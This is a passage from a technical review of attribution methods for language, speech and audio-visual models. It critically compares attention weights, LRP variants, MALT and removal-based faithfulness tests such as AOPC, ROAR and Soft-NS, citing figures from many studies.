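Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

I is the identity matrix. The powers of A count paths of one step, two steps and so on. The series ends because no token can influence an earlier one. Walker and Ewetz also give a sum for a single token, but it works only if the user updates the shares after each step. As printed, the sum stops at paths of two steps and would still give "Lima" 0.

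The tests of CAGE used five attribution methods and four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, CAGE improved attribution coverage by 40% on average and up to 134%. Most of the gain came from methods that hide parts of the input. With IG, coverage rose in two models and fell slightly in the other two.

A serious weakness of the coverage measure is that an attribution can achieve perfect coverage without distinguishing relevant from irrelevant sentences. With n relevant sentences, each one counts as covered if its share of the total score is between 0.5/n and 1.5/n. In the example that Walker and Ewetz show, relevant and irrelevant sentences alternate, so there are about equal numbers of each. An attribution that gives every sentence the same score would then give each relevant sentence a share of at least 0.5/n, enough for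 all of them to count as covered. CAGE combines scores from many tokens, which could raise coverage just by making the scores more even.

Deletion tests provide better evidence. Walker and Ewetz removed the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and measured how quickly the output became less likely. CAGE did better than the direct scores in all 80 of their main comparisons, by an average of 16% on the mathematics problems and 11% on two other tasks, one of which required combining facts from a long text.

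CAGE's shares always add up to 1, so it attributes the whole answer to the prompt even when much of the answer comes from what the model learned in training. In the example, the model had learned in training that Lima is in Peru, but the scores don't reflect this. CAGE also discards negative scores, which hides any word that counted against the answer.

Multiplying shares can indicate an influence that doesn't exist. "Peru" might make "Spain" more likely only because it is a country, and any other country would have had the same effect. "Lima" would then have no effect on "Spain", but the product of the shares would still be high. To check, the user can replace "Lima" with "Lisbon" in the question and let the model write its reasoning again.

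## Do attention weights or relevance rules made for transformers explain more?

Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's output. The weights are convenient to use as attributions because the model already computes them, they are never negative, and each set adds up to 1. Several groups have adapted LRP and related methods to transformers as an alternative.

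### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models with a single attention layer. An LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces a vector hₜ for each word. The attention layer gives each word a weight αₜ, and the output depends on the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ. They reasoned that if the weights explain the output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different output.

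Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, attention weights had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with occlusion. On posts about hockey and baseball, both averages were around 0.1. On nearly every dataset, gradients and occlusion agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

Replacing the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately raised attention's agreement with gradients to about 0.65 on both datasets, so the LSTM probably causes much of the disagreement. It mixes information between words before the attention layer, so a high weight on "waste" applies to a vector that may also describe the surrounding words.

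Jain and Wallace then kept the vectors fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and for many texts the output barely changed, even though one word had originally held most of the weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both sets. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words decide the diagnosis.

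Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the search can adjust 179 weights and only has to keep one number, the model's output, unchanged. It also picks new weights for each text separately, without changing the part of the model that computes them, so there may be no trained model that would produce them. Even if a second explanation exists, the original can still be valid.

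They proposed four tests of their own. In one, they trained the models with equal weights for all words. This lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. Attention contributes almost nothing on these tasks, so changing the weights predictably has little effect. In another test, they compared eight models trained from different random seeds. For records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between seeds, which makes the alternative weights for those records less remarkable.

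For the third test, they trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the first model's outputs with different attention weights. Its training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷ is a model's output, α its attention weights, a the adversary and b the original. TVD and KL measure how far apart two distributions are, and λ controls how strongly the training favours different weights. This worked. On IMDB, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, with clearly different weights.

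The last test used fixed attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
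| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights were better than those the simple network learned on its own, so the LSTM's weights do identify useful words. On IMDB, the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights, even though the adversary classified reviews with an F1 score of 0.905. Its LSTM had probably encoded the review's sentiment in the vectors of unimportant words.

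Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that ordinary training tends to put attention on words that help to predict the label. But this result concerns how words relate to labels, and a model can attend to a useful word without relying on it. Their adversarial model also supports Jain and Wallace's main point, because it shows that two models can give nearly the same outputs while highlighting different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation.

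Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone who wants to score the input words faithfully would start with attention when other methods were designed for that purpose. The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon.

### What a weight leaves out

In a transformer, each attention weight multiplies a value vector, which holds the information the model reads from that position. Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) that the weight doesn't reflect this vector's content. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.5, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 3. The products are 0.4 and 0.6, so the position with the smaller weight contributes the longer vector.

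Multiplying by the length accounts for a vector's size but not its direction, and a long vector may lower the score of the word being explained. The model also computes its attention weights before it predicts the next word, so the same weights apply to "barking" and "crying" and cannot explain why the model scored one higher than the other.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word. In the cases where the pull towards the word was strongest, its mention in the prompt received 1.1% of the attention when the model used the word anyway and 1.2% when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. The study describes attention as a "routing" signal, which does not directly indicate what information the model uses. The attention figures are averages, so they could hide a difference in a few attention heads.

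Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, accounts for how earlier layers mix words. It multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, adjusting for the information each position keeps from the layer below. Suppose the last layer gives "not" a weight of 0.1 and "good" a weight of 0.9. In the layer below, the position of "good" takes 0.6 of its content from "not" and 0.4 from itself, while "not" keeps its own content. Rollout gives "not" a score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 and "good" a score of 0.36. CAGE combines paths in the same way for generated text. Rollout still ignores the value vectors and cannot produce a negative score.

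Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, adapted rollout to speech recognition. Their method, LEAF-X, gives more influence to attention heads that focus on a few frames:

w = (1 − H / log T)^(1/τ)

Here H is the entropy of the head's attention, which measures how spread out it is, T is the number of frames, and τ is a setting. The weight ranges from 0 for a head that spreads its attention evenly to 1 for a head that attends to a single frame. This could give high weights to the wrong heads, since some attend mostly to the first or last position whatever the input. LEAF-X partly guards against this by multiplying the attention by its gradient. It can also test how much each layer matters by switching off that layer's attention to the audio.

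On the speech recogniser Whisper, LEAF-X scored 0.45 on a deletion test where lower is better, compared with 0.58 for raw attention and 0.65 for IG. It scored 0.54 without rollout and 0.48 without the layer test. The latter is only 0.03 worse than the full method, which is no larger than the random variation that Ranjan and colleagues put at 0.03 to 0.07. They rescaled all the scores, so it is hard to relate any of these differences to transcription errors.

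### Does attention show what a speech recogniser hears?

Many speech recognisers have an encoder, which processes the sound, and a decoder, which writes the text. The decoder uses cross-attention weights to determine how much to draw on each part of the encoder's output. Developers use these weights to estimate when each word was spoken. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, tested whether the weights also show which sounds the model relies on.

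They used three models with 125 million to 878 million parameters to transcribe European Parliament speeches in English and Italian. The two larger models also translated between the two languages. For each output token, they compared the cross-attention with a saliency map from SPES, the method that hides patches of the spectrogram. Cross-attention has no frequency dimension, so they kept only the highest SPES score at each time step.

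Single attention heads agreed poorly with the maps, and so did the decoder's early layers. In the smallest model, attention averaged over all heads in a layer had a correlation with SPES of 0.111 in the first layer and 0.588 in the last. In the two larger models, averages over all heads and layers had correlations of 0.49 to 0.63.

Because the encoder mixes information across time, Papi and colleagues made a second set of maps by hiding the encoder's output vectors instead of parts of the spectrogram. Cross-attention correlated with these maps at 0.52 to 0.75. They conclude that cross-attention captures about 50% of the input's relevance and at best 52–75% of the encoder output's.

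These percentages are correlations, not shares of relevance. Suppose 10 of 100 frames matter equally and the rest do not matter at all. A map that marks those 10 frames and 10 others has a correlation of 0.67 with the true relevance. A map that marks only five of the 10 relevant frames, and no others, has a slightly higher correlation of 0.69. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two maps have in common, 27–56% for the encoder's output, but that is not a share of relevance either.

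The correlation also depends on how the SPES maps are reduced. In a preliminary test, it was 0.572 when Papi and colleagues took the highest score and 0.459 when they took the average. They had a good reason to choose the highest score, since those maps did better in a deletion test. The maps for the encoder's output needed no such reduction, which may explain some of their better agreement with attention.

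SPES is itself an attribution method, so random error in its maps would lower the correlation even if attention were perfectly faithful. If two runs of SPES had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the expected correlation between SPES and any other measure would be at most about 0.89, the square root of 0.8. Papi and colleagues call SPES a "silver reference" because no true answer is available.

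Their deletion test scores each map separately, by removing the parts of the input with the highest values in that map and measuring how quickly the transcript deteriorates. Higher scores are better. Cross-attention scored 41.2, the SPES maps with one value per time step scored 52.9, and the full SPES maps scored 91.3. The fair comparison is between the first two, because the test removes whole time steps for both, but only small patches of the spectrogram for the full maps. The test also removes sound in the same way that SPES does, which gives SPES an advantage, so attention's real shortfall may be smaller than 11.7 points.

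Attention weights are also much faster to compute. On one graphics processor, transcribing or translating a test set and recording the attention weights took 2.5 to 6.5 minutes, while SPES took about 27 hours for the smallest model and six to eight days for the largest. Averaged cross-attention is probably good enough to show roughly when a word was spoken, but it cannot show which frequencies the model used.

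### Where ordinary LRP breaks down

LRP's proportional rule works when a neuron adds up its inputs. Transformers contain three operations that do something else.

- **Normalisation** divides a vector by its own size. Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, so gradient times input adds up to zero, as it does for recordings that software has divided by their own loudness.
- **Gated layers** multiply one signal by another. For 3 × 4 = 12, gradient times input gives 12 to each factor and 24 in total. The proportional rule has no sum to divide.
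- **Softmax** turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1. If two scores are both 3, each weight is ½, and raising both scores together changes nothing. Gradient times input gives one score +0.75 and the other −0.75 for the first weight, which add up to 0 instead of ½.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, has separate rules for normalisation, products and softmax. For normalisation, it treats the size of the vector as a constant, so the vector is simply multiplied by a fixed number. For a product, it gives half the relevance to each factor. If the product of 3 and 4 has a relevance of 12, each factor gets 6. In an attention layer, half the relevance goes to the value vectors and half to the attention weights. The weights' half then passes back through the softmax, using gradient times input, to the query and key vectors.

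The softmax rule does not conserve total relevance. The example with two equal scores shows this loss, and Cascone and colleagues cite *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras and colleagues, 2025) for the same finding. They also used that paper's formulation of AttnLRP as a modified gradient times input, which makes the method easier to apply. A newer method called Dual Path Attribution uses the same rules as AttnLRP in its default settings, and the two programs' scores differed by no more than 0.000001.

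### Accounting for the whole logit

Cascone and colleagues developed MALT, a method that divides the logit of a generated word in a video caption among the model's input positions, which cover the video, the audio, the prompt and the caption so far.

A transformer keeps a running vector x at each position, and every layer adds something to it. The final vector determines the logit through a dot product with a direction R, which depends on the word. MALT moves this direction back through the layers. At each attention layer, position p receives

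c(p) = Σ over heads of αₚ · (R′ · vₚ)

where αₚ is the attention weight, vₚ is the value vector and R′ is the direction translated into that head's coordinates. This score takes account of the value vector's size and whether it pushes towards or away from the chosen word. The position with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 3 could contribute anything from −0.6 to +0.6, if R′ has a length of 1.

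To make the terms add up, MALT treats three sets of numbers from the original run as constants: the attention weights, the sizes used in normalisation and part of each gate. With these fixed, each layer satisfies

Rₗ · xₗ = Rₗ₋₁ · xₗ₋₁ + contributions of the positions + bias

The bias is a constant that some models add to their value vectors. When we sum this equation over all layers, the intermediate terms cancel because each appears once on each side. This leaves the logit on the left and, on the right, the contributions, the biases and a small term for the vector that entered the first layer. Over 74,771 generated tokens, the average error was 0.11%, due to rounding.

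Cascone and colleagues stress that reconstructing the logit does not establish that the attribution is faithful. One reason is that MALT has to divide each gate's product between its two factors, normally in equal halves, and any division gives the same total. When they varied the division for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the share of the logit assigned to earlier caption text ranged from 5% to 28% for words describing sounds. The share assigned to biases and other terms outside the four sources went from 59% down to 23%. Video's total contribution remained larger than audio's under every division, so that finding is more reliable than the exact shares.

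Much of an exact total can also come from terms that explain little. In VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV, biases made up a median of 76% of the logit. MALT assigns a contribution to the position where the model read the information, which may not be where the information came from. If the caption already contains "crying", for example, the model can get information about the sound from that word.

### Do the contributions predict what happens when the evidence is gone?

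Cascone and colleagues checked MALT by silencing the audio or blacking out the video while keeping the caption fixed. They compared each word's original audio or video contribution with the fall in its logit. "Same sign" is the percentage of words whose logit fell when the contribution was positive or rose when it was negative, excluding very small values.

| Model | Video: same sign | Video: correlation | Audio: same sign | Audio: correlation |
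|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 93% | 0.46 | 48% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 91% | 0.47 | 91% | 0.57 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 94% | 0.30 | 91% | 0.78 |
| Ola-7B | 65% | 0.50 | 81% | 0.76 |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 77% | 0.35 | 54% | 0.79 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 92% | 0.58 | 43% | 0.13 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 59% | 0.21 | 44% | 0.03 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 4B | 91% | 0.69 | 61% | 0.29 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | 88% | 0.67 | 65% | 0.42 |

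Blacking out the picture nearly always lowers the logit, so guessing "positive" for every word would score 94% for video in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and 96% in VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV. The percentages above 90 are therefore less informative than the correlations, which a constant guess cannot produce.

Qwen2.5-Omni 3B has the highest audio correlation but gets the sign right only 48% of the time, probably because the model compensates for missing sound by relying more on the video. For words naming the source of a sound, silence reduced the average audio contribution by 0.66 but the video contribution rose by 0.69, so the logit hardly changed. When Cascone and colleagues used Shapley values, which also measure the effect of removing the sound when the picture is already gone, the signs agreed for 95% of words, but the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.48.

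In the two MiniCPM-o models, audio contributions barely predicted the effect of replacing audio with silence. Using quiet white noise instead of silence did not improve the predictions much, so the choice of replacement cannot fully explain the weak relationship.

They also compared MALT with other methods on three of the models. One was ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2023. It estimates how each layer mixes information from the input positions and uses those estimates to trace contributions back to them. The table gives the correlation between each method's audio score and the drop in the logit after silencing.

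| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, average of all layers | 0.39 | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Attention × length of value vector | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| AttnLRP | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| MALT | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

On the first two models, accounting for the length of the value vectors improved on plain attention, as one would expect from Kobayashi's argument, and the methods designed for transformers performed even better. The differences were much smaller for video. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, plain attention had a correlation of 0.39 and MALT had a correlation of 0.46.

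A stricter comparison tests whether each method can identify the modality whose removal lowers the logit more, giving equal weight to words that depend more on sound and words that depend more on the picture. Guessing scores 50%. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, MALT scored 76%, AttnLRP 75% and ALTI-Logit 71%, while the attention-based versions scored 50–55% because their answer was almost always video. In VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV, MALT and AttnLRP both scored 74% and ALTI-Logit 61%. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, all three scored close to 50%.

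AttnLRP's scores for input positions accounted for a median of only 18–33% of the logit, yet they predicted the effects of removing positions about as well as MALT's did. Having scores that add up exactly to the logit therefore seems to do little to improve these predictions. It is more useful for tracking how much each part of the input contributes, including shifts such as the one from sound to picture in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B.

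The most convincing test combined the video from one clip with the audio from another, for example a crying baby with the sound of a motorcycle. If the caption mentions the motorcycle, that word has to come from the audio. In all six models that produced enough such words, MALT attributed them more to audio than to video on average. AttnLRP did equally well on the three models where Cascone and colleagues compared the methods, and ALTI-Logit was somewhat less consistent.

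All of these tests sum the scores over a whole soundtrack or video. They support using MALT or AttnLRP to judge whether a word came from the sound or the picture, at least in models where the scores predict the effect of removal. They do not test whether the methods find the right second of sound, which would require silencing short stretches one at a time.

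## Do tests that remove parts of the input measure faithfulness?

Nobody knows exactly which parts of an input a large model relied on, so researchers usually check an attribution indirectly. They remove the parts with the highest scores and measure how far the model's output falls. The deletion scores for SPES and the log-odds for the variants of IG came from tests like this. Such a test directly measures how well a ranking predicts the effect of one kind of removal. This is close to faithfulness if the model responds sensibly to inputs with missing parts, but many models don't.

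A deletion curve plots the model's output as parts of the input are removed, from the highest attribution score to the lowest. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and restores the parts in the same order. With a good attribution, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, summarise a curve by its average drop, known as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

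AOPC = (1/N) · Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x without the first i parts)]

Here N is the number of parts, and the sum runs from i = 1 to N. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC from removing the highest-scoring parts first, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency is the AOPC from removing the lowest-scoring parts first, so a lower value is better. After i steps of the sufficiency test, only the N − i highest-scoring parts remain, so the test uses the same inputs as an insertion curve, in reverse order.

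### When either of two words is enough

Redundant evidence is also a problem for these tests. Suppose the complaint model, which outputs 1 if a message contains "refund" or "broken" and 0 otherwise, receives "Broken kettle, refund please". The table shows the model's output after each deletion for three rankings of the words.

| Ranking, highest first | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | 4 deleted | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
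|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund, broken, kettle, please | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| refund, kettle, please, broken | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| kettle, please, refund, broken | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The ranking in the top row is correct, but deleting its first word changes nothing because "broken" is still there. A study that deleted only the top quarter of the words would score this ranking 0, the same as the ranking that starts with "kettle". The middle ranking finds only one of the two cues. It gets the best possible sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness, so reporting only one of these measures can easily mislead readers.

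### Comparing one model with another

Even the correct ranking scores only 0.75 on comprehensiveness for this model. If the model needed both words instead of either, deleting "refund" alone would reduce the output to 0, and the same ranking would score 1. The ranking is correct for both models, so the difference in score comes from the models themselves.

Edin and colleagues show that this happens even with linear models, where the true attributions are known. One model weights its four inputs by 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and another by 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With every input set to 1, the true attributions give a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model scores higher only because it concentrates its weight on fewer inputs.

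Their solution is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion could achieve for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The printed formula has the highest value in the numerator, which must be a misprint because the paper's algorithm subtracts the lowest. With the lowest value there instead, the correct ranking for "Broken kettle, refund please" has a comprehensiveness of 1 whether the model needs one cue or both.

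Trying every order is only practical for very short texts. For longer ones, the method uses a beam search, which builds the order word by word and keeps only the best few partial orders at each step. Keeping five was enough for most datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news articles, needed 1,000. With five, a 100-token text took about a minute on one GPU, and a 512-token text took about ten minutes.

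The limits varied a lot among the 12 language models tested. On short Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the highest achievable comprehensiveness score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first model and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models without correcting for these limits.

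Normalising changed the rankings of models much more than the rankings of attribution methods. Kendall's τ between the rankings before and after normalising ranged from 0.25 to 1.00 for models, and from 0.81 to 0.99 for methods. Someone who only wants to choose a method for one model can probably skip the extra computation. But normalising doesn't make the deletion test more valid, because the limits it uses come from the same damaged texts as the scores.

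### Is the model reacting to the gaps?

The main objection to removal tests is that they use off-distribution inputs. If a model has never received a sentence with half its words blanked out, its output may change because the sentence is unusual, regardless of which words are missing.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious this can be for images. Their network classified 76.7% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information to classify most of the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

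This distinction may not matter if the aim is to predict what a model does when a word goes missing, because its reaction to the gap is part of the answer. But most readers of a heatmap want to know what the model did with the intact sentence. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for testing on inputs like those in the model's training data because of "social alignment", roughly the idea that an explanation should mean what people take it to mean.

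### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues propose ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Calculate attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Compare their accuracy on the altered test images with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

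If the attributions found the useful pixels, the new networks should do worse than networks trained after random removal. The researchers trained five networks for each setting, on three image datasets. Plain gradients, IG and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random scores. Two methods that combine the attributions for several noisy copies of an image did far better, one by averaging the squared attributions and the other by taking their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions without squaring them, did worse than a single attribution.

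ROAR's most obvious weakness is that it tests different networks from the one the attributions explain. Suppose a classifier recognises sick flocks by the noise of a fan, and an attribution correctly highlights that noise. If the noise is removed, a retrained classifier may learn to recognise coughs instead and be just as accurate. The correct attribution would then score poorly on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when accuracy doesn't fall, either the attribution was wrong or the data contained redundant information.

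*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test also has a persistent bias towards blurry maps. One likely reason is that a blurry map marks whole patches, so removing the marked pixels also removes the neighbours that a retrained network could have used to fill the gap. If so, the bias could be severe for sound, where neighbouring values are even more alike than in images.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and tried to solve the redundancy problem. In their example, "The movie is great. I really liked it.", masking "great" still leaves "liked". Ordinary ROAR keeps using the original ranking, which may give "liked" a low score because the original model didn't need it. Recursive ROAR recalculates the attributions with the retrained model after each round of masking. That model has to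 rely on "liked", so a faithful method should now give it a high score.

They masked 10% of the tokens in each round and summarised the results in one number:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked)

A value of 0 means the method did no better than random masking, and a negative value means it did worse. The table gives the results, in percent, for three of the eight datasets. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in bAbI-3 is to answer questions about artificial stories.

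| | SNLI: LSTM | SNLI: RoBERTa | IMDB: LSTM | IMDB: RoBERTa | bAbI-3: LSTM | bAbI-3: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.5 | – | 29.8 | – | 77.7 | – |
| Gradient length | 18.7 | 50.7 | 3.1 | 25.4 | 73.0 | 34.0 |
| Gradient × input | −10.7 | 41.0 | 28.4 | 16.9 | 53.9 | 22.4 |
| IG | −13.9 | 56.7 | 32.5 | 35.1 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

IG is the best method for RoBERTa on SNLI and the worst for the LSTM on the same data. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and that IG rarely does well enough to justify about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Attention did well in the LSTM, which is evidence against treating the low correlations found by Jain and Wallace as proof that attention is unfaithful. Some of these numbers are very uncertain, though. For example, the 95% interval for IG with RoBERTa on bAbI-3 runs from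 about −77 to −10.

Retraining also creates a clue that wasn't in the original data. If "bad" counts as evidence for a negative label, the procedure masks it in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones. The next model can then learn that "bad" means a review is positive. Madsen and colleagues argue that this effect can only make a method look less faithful than it is. It could still change which of two methods scores higher if it is larger for one than the other.

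### Teaching the model to expect gaps

Retraining is unnecessary if the model being explained can already process masked text. Pretraining for BERT-style models usually masks about 12% or 15% of tokens, far less than a deletion curve requires. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* adds masking to fine-tuning. Half of each batch stays intact to preserve normal performance. For each text in the other half, the procedure picks a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random.

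The paper applied this to RoBERTa on 16 datasets and added a check that earlier studies had left out. The check is a statistical test that compares the model's internal activations for masked test texts with those for masked validation texts, to detect inputs that are unusual for the model. If an input passes, the test found no evidence that it is unusual, but it still may be. The deletion test then recomputes the attributions at each step, as in Recursive ROAR, but uses the same model throughout.

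With these models, methods that hide tokens generally scored higher on faithfulness than gradient methods, although some gradient methods also improved. The token-hiding methods did better partly because the test hides tokens in the same way. The clearest case is a method that uses beam search to find the masking order that scores best on the faithfulness test itself. A high score on that test confirms that the search worked, but users would need another test to learn more.

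Madsen and colleagues extend the idea from fine-tuning to all of training for Steerling-8B, the language model that learns to restore masked text. They define faithfulness as requiring both that the scores predict what happens when someone changes the input and that the model was trained to handle that kind of change. Ordinary deletion tests check only the first condition. I think this is the right way to divide the problem, but it doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained.

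### Softer removal

Another approach removes tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. This takes account of the scores themselves as well as their order. Zhao and Shan used two such measures for language models in 2024, normalised soft sufficiency (Soft-NS) and normalised soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC):

Soft-NS = max(0, D(empty) − D(kept)) / D(empty)

Soft-NC = D(removed) / D(empty)

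D is the Hellinger distance between the next-token probabilities for the altered text and those for the full text. In the "kept" text, token i is kept with probability sᵢ, its attribution score on a scale from 0 to 1. In the "removed" text, it is removed with that probability. The "empty" text has every embedding set to zero. Higher is better for both measures.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a serious flaw in these measures. The average attribution score equals the expected share of the input's tokens that remain in the "kept" text. Suppose two methods rank four words identically, but the first gives them scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and the second gives them half those scores. The "kept" text will average three words for the first method and 1.5 for the second. Larger scores therefore tend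 to raise Soft-NS by preserving more of the text and Soft-NC by removing more of it, so a method can improve on both measures without identifying the important words any better.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. With α = ½ they become 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The scores keep the same order, and every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

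The table compares the original and corrected Soft-NS for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb reviews. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a baseline input. Value Zeroing sets a token's representation inside the model to zero and measures the effect. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method. The two score columns have different scales, so only the rankings are comparable.

| Method | Words kept in the original test | Original Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NS |
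|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

In the original test, random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM. After the correction, random scores fell to last, attention rose from seventh to first, and Value Zeroing rose from last to second. This is strong evidence that the original measure mostly reflected how many words remained in the input.

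Grad-ELLM works much like MALT but keeps only positive contributions. At each layer, the score of token i is

Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ · Σ꜀ w꜀vᵢ꜀)

where vᵢ꜀ is entry c of the value vector and w꜀ is the gradient of the logit with respect to that entry of the attention layer's output. Instead of the model's attention weight, λᵢ is the raw attention score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which spreads the attribution over more tokens. The method takes about 0.3 seconds for an IMDb review, compared with 6.5 for IG and 45 for Value Zeroing.

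Huang and Chan report that Grad-ELLM has the best average corrected Soft-NC for both Llama and Mistral, a model of similar size, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. For Llama, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.919 over five datasets and DeepLIFT averaged 0.887, but both scored above 2 on one dataset, BoolQ. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and comes fourth, behind Value Zeroing and attention, both at 0.57, and very narrowly behind DeepLIFT. For Mistral, Grad-ELLM leads DeepLIFT by 0.003. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers that Grad-ELLM combines to get the best result for each dataset and model, while most of the other methods used default settings.

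No method clearly leads on corrected Soft-NS. In ordinary insertion tests on Llama, Grad-ELLM ranked seventh of nine, probably because its scores are spread out, which makes the exact order of the top words less certain. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. For Mistral on short film reviews, random scores had the highest corrected Soft-NC of the nine methods.

The correction also doesn't solve the off-distribution problem. Despite its name, soft removal sets the whole embedding of each removed token to zero, so every sampled text has gaps as abrupt as those in an ordinary deletion test. Huang and Chan acknowledge that these inputs may differ from natural text.

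### Removing bands of machine noise

Removal tests for sound face the same problems, and the choice of what unit to remove matters even more. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, 2026) tested attributions for a model that detects machine faults from sound. The model learns from recordings of normal operation and gives unusual sounds a high anomaly score. The study used recordings of 14 types of machine, such as fans, bearings and toy trains, and divided each spectrogram into five frequency bands, each 1,600 Hz wide.

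For each band, they calculated the average attribution and how much the anomaly score changed when they set the band to zero. They then ranked the bands by each measure and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings.

| Method | Overall correlation | Lowest machine | Highest machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 | 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 | 0.922 |
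| IG | 0.530 | 0.353 | 0.949 |
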